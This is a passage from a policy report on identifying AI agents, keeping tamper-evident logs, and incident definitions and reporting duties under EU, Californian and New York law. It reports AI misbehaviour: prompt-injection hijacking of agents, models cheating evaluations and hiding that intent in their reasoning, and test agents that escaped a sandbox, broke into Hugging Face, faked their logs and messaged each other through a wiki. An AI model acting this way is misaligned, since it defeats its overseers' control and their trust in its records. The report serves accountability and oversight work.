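The payment company must also be able to trust the list of parties. In some designs, every party signs its own link, so the chain both proves permission and records who passed the job to whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers this strong evidence but notes that deployments mixing different systems can't always make every party sign. If the lamp vendor runs older software that doesn't sign, the payment company can verify the chain only up to the refund agent. It must then either refuse a legitimate refund or accept the rest of the chain without verification.

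The link can also be lost when an agent uses several services. If one agent refunds the lamp, cancels a replacement delivery and emails the customer, the payment company, the courier and the email provider may each identify it by a different token. Chan and colleagues stress that OAuth tokens are specific to a service, so they can't connect an agent's activity across companies or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. An identifier recognised by all three companies could make both connections, but it would be of little use until most services recognised it.

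### Where the proposals stand

The idea of agent identifiers is recent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which Chan also led, suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent, and through the agent to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* added binding and certification a year later, but it is a research agenda and leaves many questions open, such as where identifiers should be mandatory.

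South and colleagues extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, so that services could reuse systems they already run. South also worked on the OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which takes this approach further. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the agent. It cites a proposed extension, "OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users", as one way to implement delegation. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged all such frameworks too new to know whether they would work at scale.

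Internet engineers are trying to close the gaps that appear when an agent passes a job on. A draft called Transaction Tokens would carry the terms of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that permissions shrink at each step. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) builds on existing ways to give running programs their own identities. In an August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still described WIMSE as emerging. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states that the web's existing standard for verifiable credentials covers a single hand-over. An agent-auditing architecture proposed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would also record later hand-overs.

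Protocols that agents already use define permissions less precisely. The Agent-to-Agent protocol, for example, standardises how two endpoints authenticate each other, but its permission scopes are coarse, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A coarse scope might let an agent use the refund tool, whereas the payment company would want to permit only a refund of order 5512 to the card that paid for it.

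NIST's own project has moved slowly. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed to demonstrate agent identity using existing standards and commercial products, and to publish a practice guide. NIST asked industry basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last for one task or permanently. It received more than 600 formal responses. By November the demonstration was still only planned (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), although NIST had followed the August post with a second one on design tenets for agent identity systems.

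In September 2026, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting both people's and agents' access tokens from misuse.

The planned project will cover agents inside enterprises, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Starting with enterprise agents is sensible, but payment companies and online shops most need help with unfamiliar external agents.

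### How many companies can tell an agent from a person

The best-known figure comes from a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 per cent said their organisation could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that they could not distinguish the two "very clearly". This is a weaker claim, because it might also count organisations that can usually tell them apart.

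The credentials organisations gave their agents help explain the confusion. Forty-three per cent of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31 per cent let agents operate under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36 per cent gave agents a dedicated identity and 12 per cent were unsure which approach they used. Many organisations used several of these approaches at once.

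Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. More importantly, the survey recorded what staff believed about their systems and did not test any logs, so it can't show how often an investigator would fail to tell an agent's action from a person's. *Agentic workforce is scaling faster than identity and security frameworks can adapt* (2026), a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey also paid for by an identity vendor, reported that 84 per cent of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access. Both surveys probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, but exaggeration can't easily account for the widespread use of shared accounts.

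Governments have similar trouble. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, acknowledged that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Agent identity may spread first in payments, because merchants and card companies lose money when they misidentify an agent. Besides Google's protocol, *Provable Authority* lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. With several competing protocols, one merchant may be unable to identify an agent that another merchant recognizes.

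### Stolen, shared and missing identities

Many agents carry bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. According to NIST's August post, people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a thief copies agent 7's token and uses it, the payment company's records will show the thief's requests as agent 7's. Requiring the sender to prove that it holds a matching key makes many stolen tokens unusable, and short expiry times limit how long the rest work. Another design, MiniScope, keeps reusable credentials with an intermediary so that the agent can't leak them.

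Keys and delegation records don't identify an attacker who takes control of the agent itself, for example by hiding instructions in a customer's message, because the hijacked agent still holds the right key and a valid delegation. Enterprise Security Tech describes a report that warns of compromised agents approving payments while looking legitimate in audit logs. The records would still lead to the correct agent and company, but investigators would need the agent's full trace to find the hidden instructions.

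When several senders share credentials, any of them could have taken a given action. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account is also hard to tell apart from the employee. This weakens non-repudiation, the assurance that nobody can credibly deny having authorised an action. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that holding a user's credential is therefore not enough evidence that the user authorised a particular action, especially when the agent chooses its own next step under a standing instruction. The record of an action should also identify the agent and the part of the delegation that covered the action.

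People who run a model on their own machines can remove its identifier or make one up. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines network logs in which an intruding agent calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". This label doesn't prove that the agent runs on Claude, let alone that Anthropic, Claude's developer, told it to break in. *How to Count AIs* also argues that, other things being equal, owners will prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace to them. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to omit the identifier. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, did not immediately learn who was behind an agent attack on it.

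A service can refuse agents that lack a verified identity. This works for a payment company whose customers all have accounts, but it is harder for a public website, because ordinary programs also lack agent identifiers and an agent can pass for a human visitor. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like CAPTCHAs as a stopgap, but these work only while agents can be told apart from people and other software by their behaviour. Identification therefore works best on agents whose owners want to be recognised. It can still be useful against other agents if valuable services, such as payments, are closed to anonymous agents.

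### Privacy and disclosure after an incident

A system that can trace every agent can also track the people who use them. A consumer's agent might look up an illness, contact a lawyer and search for a new job in one afternoon. If it shows the same identifier each time, the three services could combine their records into a profile of its owner. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked records to learn which agents are worth hijacking and which websites they visit most. Jenkins and colleagues call this a traceability paradox because logs kept to protect users can also be used to monitor them.

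An agent can be traceable without the public knowing who is responsible for it. Under a pseudonymous scheme, a service sees an identifier and proof that a real person or company is responsible for the agent. A trusted intermediary holds the name and reveals it only when there is good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. Jenkins and colleagues say each party should be able to get the answers it is entitled to without seeing irrelevant personal information. For example, a seller disputing a refund could learn which company's agent requested it without reading the customer's messages.

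Giving an agent a different pseudonym for each service prevents the services from linking its activity, but it also hides an agent that is harming several of them at once. The intermediary could still connect the pseudonyms, so it would be as useful to hackers and intrusive governments as to investigators. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to demand a name, and on what grounds. Disclosure after an incident also depends on the victim noticing the harm before the intermediary deletes its records.

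These concerns apply much less to the refund agent. The shop already has to identify itself to its bank, and it loses little if the payment company can recognise its agent. The case for anonymity is much stronger for an individual whose agent only reads public web pages. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use of agents, and whether to require it should probably depend on what the agent can do to others. An agent that moves money should have somebody's name on file, even if hardly anyone can see it.

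## Keeping records that investigators can trust

An identifier shows an investigator which agent acted, but only records made at the time can show what the agent had read, what instructions it was following and whether anyone had approved its work. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent reads each application, scores it out of 100 and rejects anyone who scores below 50. Seven weeks after a rejection, a well-qualified applicant complains, and somebody has to find out what happened.

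### What a useful record holds

The investigator needs the agent's inputs (the application and anything else it read), its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the exact versions of the model and scaffolding. The record should also contain every tool call and response, any reasoning the model wrote before acting, the permissions in force, and any human approvals or overrides. It also has to list later changes to the system, because the agent running in week seven may differ from the one that rejected the applicant.

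A gap in the record can lead an investigator to the wrong cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a support agent that gives customers personalised advice based on their order history, but gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup. An investigator who read only the replies would suspect the model. They also describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. The log must show both what the tool returned and what the scaffolding passed to the model to expose a fault like this, so Ezell and colleagues recommend logging each component separately.

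Two incidents in 2025 show why investigators also need a record of changes to prompts and models. In May, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log that gave only the model's version would have missed the change. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. A change log that omits minor changes could therefore miss the cause of a failure.

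*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording an agent's objectives, permissions and configuration when a run starts, then adding human approvals, overrides and corrections as they happen. The paper illustrates this scheme with an email agent but doesn't test it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes also preserving organisational records, such as documented safeguards and the rules on who approves what. In the screening case, these records might show that nobody was ever assigned to review rejections.

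Some systems record full detail only when an alarm goes off. This saves space but works only if the alarm catches most failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The screening agent's alarm probably wouldn't have gone off either, since rejecting applicants is part of the agent's job.

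### What to report and what to keep

Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
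| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Documents on training, evaluation and risk measures; a change log for each version |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do, what it collects about the user | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, any errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before, during and after |

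Web pages change, so a report should link to archived copies of any public documentation as it stood when the incident occurred. After a severe incident, investigators may also need secure access to the scaffolding code or the model itself, in the same version and runtime environment as at the time of the incident. This requires someone to keep old versions working, which is much harder than keeping text files.

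Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Developers could keep logs from riskier uses, such as financial decisions or online purchases, for longer from the start. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Under the 30-day default, the logs would have been deleted 19 days before the rejected applicant complained. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse.

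### Detecting an altered entry

Someone who fears blame may be tempted to edit the log. Engineers can make edits visible with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing the text almost certainly changes it. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i)).

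Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler H. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds a number standing for the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from h(0) = 0, and the number 2 stands for "reject".

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens application 311 | 37 × 0 + 311 = 311 | 311 |
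| 2. Agent scores it 64 | 37 × 311 + 64 = 11,571 | 571 |
| 3. Agent rejects it (2) | 37 × 571 + 2 = 21,129 | 129 |

The pass mark is 50, so these entries show that the agent rejected someone who had passed. If an employee changes the 64 to 46 to make the rejection look correct, an investigator who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 553 instead of the logged 571. If the employee has also replaced 571 with 553, the third fingerprint comes out as 463 instead of 129. To hide the edit, the employee would have to replace every later fingerprint as well.

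An employee who controls the logger can do this. The formula contains no secret, so the employee can replace 129 with 463 and the whole chain will look valid. The forgery is detectable only if somebody else kept the original 129. If the company sent its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, the employee could rewrite at most the last hour's entries without being caught. The auditor's copy would also reveal deletions from the end of the log, which otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

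Fingerprints can't reveal an event that the logger never recorded. If the agent searched for the applicant on social media through a tool that the logger didn't cover, the chain would still be intact, but the search would be missing from it. Another company's records might reveal the search. The draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a logger could also record a missing human approval as its own entry.

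A chain also preserves false entries. If the agent writes "references checked" without checking them, the fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the words since.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent that keeps its own log can get the log wrong in ways that a hash chain won't detect. It may misreport a step for the same reason that it got the step wrong. An agent that can edit files may also alter or delete its log by mistake, because of hidden instructions in something it read, or to make its work look better. An OpenAI case discussed later in this report involved altered transcripts.

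The recorder should therefore sit between the agent and its tools, where it can copy each request and response without relying on the model to describe them. It should use a credential that the agent doesn't have, and write to storage that allows entries to be added but not changed. The agent must also have no other route to the tools, or it could act without leaving a record. These measures protect the log from the agent but not from the company that runs the recorder, so the outside copy of the fingerprints is still necessary.

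Even a well-placed recorder misses some things. Ezell and colleagues point out that a browser agent's log, made up of snapshots, may not show whether someone agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Developers may also have to ask users for other evidence, such as their account settings or installed software.

Robotics researchers proposed a similar design before language-model agents were common. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, as many road vehicles already do. It would continuously record what the robot sensed, the commands sent to its motors and its control decisions, all with timestamps. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, which work among people in places like care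 homes.

The RoboTIPS project planned to test the idea with mock accidents in which volunteers would play the people involved, the witnesses and the investigators. The organisers would know the true cause, so they could check whether the investigators found it. A mock accident can't test whether a manufacturer would hand over damaging records after a real injury.

Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can score well for users and badly for investigators, for example if it displays clear explanations but saves no records. Buyers can use the grades to specify what they want or to assess an existing product. The standard doesn't set a minimum grade for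 every system, so a claim of conformity means little unless it states the grades.

### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they act. This can be the most informative part of the log for an investigator. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending a malicious email. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures need different fixes, and the reasoning text might have helped investigators tell which one occurred.

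An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals its plans. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment cited by Ezell and colleagues, an agent's reasoning revealed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. But the same research found that when developers penalised models for thinking about cheating, the models could learn to hide the intention and still cheat. Investigators' trust in the reasoning should therefore depend partly on how the developer trained the model, which is another reason to keep training records.

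Models can also fail to mention what influenced their answers when they are under no such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

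These figures imply that silence is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the screening agent was swayed by an applicant's age, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention age. If the agent would admit such an influence a quarter of the time, and would never mention age otherwise, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43 per cent.

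An explicit statement such as "reject, too old" would be much stronger evidence, though still worth testing by changing the age and running the case again. Both models date from early 2025, and a newer model's rate could be higher or lower.

More recent proposals rely on reasoning text anyway. Cheng and colleagues include it in "decision journals" meant to explain an agent's decisions, but don't test whether the explanations are true. Sidhu and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's safety framework may call for automated monitoring of a model's reasoning once the model becomes capable enough to undermine human control. Monitoring is the safer use, because a monitor can be useful even if it catches only some bad plans, while an explanation of a particular rejection has to be right about that rejection. Reasoning text should therefore be kept and read, but it can't establish why a model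 acted unless other evidence agrees.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

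Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text). Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, as the appliedAI Institute explains. The company with the screening agent would therefore have its logs in week seven. But Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or reasoning text, so the logs could meet the Act's requirements and still not explain the rejection.

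These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment screening agent sold to private employers in 2026 and never redesigned might never have to keep a log under the Act. The duties for robots and other machines will move to the EU's machinery rules, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

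The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office a power similar to the extension Ezell and colleagues recommend. For systems under its supervision, the Office can order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, but an order can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging in general, and the CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it to fit the AI Act. The German technology association VDE summarised the ISO/IEC draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). Under that draft, systems would log events during normal operation, when an automatic check finds something, and when a person intervenes. Entries would include error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, with times and component identifiers. Access rules would determine who may read, write or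 delete them.

The draft emphasizes errors, which suits conventional software better than agents, because an agent that wrongly rejects an applicant may report no error. It also sets no fixed log format, although an annex offers a sample data structure. This flexibility makes the standard easy to adopt, but an investigator may have to reconcile several suppliers' logs by hand.

The CEN draft would sometimes require providers to keep logs for longer than the Act's six months. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, they must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. But the draft defines traceability as the ability to verify that a system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The screening agent could pass that test because its intended purpose includes rejecting applicants.

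Neither standard was final in mid-2026. The vote on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) closed in February 2026, and the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). In July, Luxembourg's standards portal still listed both as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). CEN plans to publish its standard on 30 May 2027, which would give providers about six months before the first duties apply.

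### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Storage cost is a weak reason for deleting text logs early, though companies often give it. If each application produces 200 kilobytes of log and the company receives 10,000 a month, six months of records take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An agent that works through a screen can need far more space. If it saves a hundred one-megabyte screenshots per task, the same number of tasks would fill six terabytes. A deployer could reduce that by keeping only the screenshots taken just before and after an action that changes something.

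Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who sees a record than to destroy it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could examine a model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. A developer could also give a regulator the fingerprint of each new system prompt and keep the prompt itself private. After an incident, the developer would have to produce a prompt that matched the fingerprint. However, outsiders can't check an analysis they aren't allowed to see. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to do the analysis well alone, and propose releasing part of the data publicly or reporting trends to an oversight body.

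Fear of liability is harder to deal with. Ezell and colleagues note that companies don't know how the law will treat the incident data they collect, which discourages them from collecting it. Reed and colleagues worry that a firm that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself, and this concern applies to logs too. Voluntary retention will therefore tend to be weakest at the companies with the most to hide, which is a good argument for a legal minimum.

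The strongest objection to keeping detailed logs is privacy. A screening agent's log contains thousands of people's work histories, and perhaps their illnesses and family circumstances. Replacing names with codes does not fully protect them, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Collecting less data protects people better, but may leave out details an investigator needs.

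The company can keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It could delete the applications and the agent's reasoning after six months, but keep versions, tool names, permissions and approvals for several years. Deletion doesn't have to break the hash chain if the personal text is stored elsewhere and each entry contains only a fingerprint of it. The company should add a random number to each text before taking its fingerprint, and delete the number along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short text and check the guess against the fingerprint.

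Six months may still be too short for some harms. One rejected applicant can complain within days, but a pattern of rejecting older applicants may take a year of results to notice, and by then the company will have deleted the applications that would prove it. The company could keep a small random sample of complete records for longer, with tighter limits on access. When it learns of a possible incident, it should immediately stop deleting any records that might be relevant.

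## What counts as an incident and who must report it

Once a company has secured its records, it has to decide whether to report the event to anyone outside the company. A law requires a report only if the event fits that law's definition of an incident. The definitions differ most over near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

### Five definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, or a breach of human rights or of certain laws, including labour and intellectual property law. The harm can be of any severity, but it must have occurred.

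The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has a lower threshold. It accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an event can qualify even if the harm is unproven or did not occur.

Legal definitions are narrower, because every event that meets one creates work for a company and a possible fine. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues, who compare these definitions, point out that near misses don't count.

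SB 53, California's law on the most capable ("frontier") models, took effect in January 2026. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage
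- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the last of these categories can include a near miss. If a model escaped its developer's control for a month but hurt and deceived nobody, the developer would have nothing to report. Legislators chose this late in the process, and a California State Assembly analysis records amendments that limited some categories to events that result in harm.

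New York's RAISE Act originally counted only incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act copies California's definition.

| Definition | Do near misses count? | How severe must the harm be? | Is loss of control enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | No | Any harm of a listed kind | No |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Any harm or near harm, even if only alleged | Only if it nearly caused harm |
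| EU AI Act | No | Serious, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer | Death or bodily injury, or a catastrophe | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California |

### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. The agents injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

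This event clearly belongs in the AI Incident Database. It probably meets the OECD's definition too, since breaking into a company's systems arguably harms its property and the definition sets no minimum level of harm. The laws are harder to apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the facts with California's definition of an incident. Three of the four categories require harm on a scale that didn't occur, so only the deception category could apply. That category has three requirements, all of which must be met.

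The first is deception of the developer. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because the agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information but might simply have tried every available route to the answer. At that point, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Deception became much easier to argue in August, when an independent report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

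SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's view that the event could still qualify seems closer to the text.

The third part, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. An agent that can hack a company unaided could do more damage than one that can't, but Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in capability increase the damage an agent could do. They consider a break-in with no injuries far short of mass casualties.

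The state took the same view. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer that doesn't have to report an incident to California probably wouldn't have to report it to them either.

In the EU, the incident would be reportable if the harm to Hugging Face's property was serious, or if the agents infringed a law that protects fundamental rights, such as data protection law. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other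 lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

One reason for doubt is that the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the reporting duty might apply because of that model if it was already on the market. It would be odd if a company never had to report on its most capable and least restricted models.

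### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office and said it had been in touch with law enforcement. The AI Office found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient. It sent the company a request for information, and another to Anthropic about a separate incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

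OpenAI formally reported only one of two other incidents. Its agents had spent two months using a dormant German wiki to pass each other messages. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about this, but wouldn't say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission also confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems.

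The wiki report is surprising because the agents stole nothing there and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Hugging Face break-in did more damage. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that OpenAI may have filed anyway because it had just promised to disclose more and because, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators therefore can't treat the number of reports a company files as a measure of how many serious incidents it has had.

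### Detecting and sorting incidents

Every reporting duty depends on someone noticing the event. Developers usually monitor in layers. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs while it runs, and slower, more thorough classifiers examine whatever the filters flag. Developers also periodically review pooled logs for patterns that no single conversation would show.

Staff then need to triage the alarms by dismissing the false ones, grading the rest by severity and passing each to a team that can deal with it. False alarms can easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent actions a day, ten of which are harmful. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, staff receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than 1 per cent are real. The field also has no standard severity scale, so two companies may grade the same event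 differently.

Automated monitoring misses many incidents. In the cloud-services study mentioned earlier, people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That study covered production incidents in general. Monitors may well miss a larger share of agent incidents, because a crashed service is far easier to detect than an agent that runs without errors but pursues the wrong goal.

The summer's events fit that suspicion. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI's monitoring also missed the agents on the German wiki, which outside researchers discovered. The EU code of practice lists public forums among the places a developer may choose to monitor, and such monitoring might have found the wiki's roughly 18,000 posts.

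Some harms are invisible to both the developer and the deployer, such as when an agent gives thousands of people slightly bad advice. Only the people affected can report these. Their complaints may reach a company as bug reports, or appear in police records or the news.

Public databases collect part of this material. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports from reputable outlets, while the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public and ranks its contributors to encourage more. The AIAAIC database also accepts submissions and includes events that might have caused harm. These databases contain what journalists and volunteers noticed, so a rise in entries may reflect more coverage as much as more failures. Counting is also difficult because nobody has settled whether one fault that harms people in fifty deployments is one incident or fifty. The AI Incident Database has several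 schemes for classifying causes or harms, but editors have not applied any of them to every entry.

Poor detection also weakens the reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act. The time limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it may never start for a company that monitors badly.

### The reporting duties

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Content | Maximum penalty |
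|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An initial report, which may be incomplete, then a full one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
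| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Relevant information on the incident and possible corrective measures | As above |
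| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Little more than the date and a brief summary | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours | As in California | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

An ordinary business agent that wrongly pays out money would normally fall outside all four.

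The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has the most detailed procedure. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A provider that wants to fix a dangerous fault immediately should therefore notify them first and save a copy of the faulty version. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under Article 73, providers of some high-risk systems need to report only infringements of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty.

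Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. The Commission had to issue guidance on the article by August 2025 but published only a draft that September. Sidhu and colleagues' 2026 survey still describes the accompanying templates as drafts.

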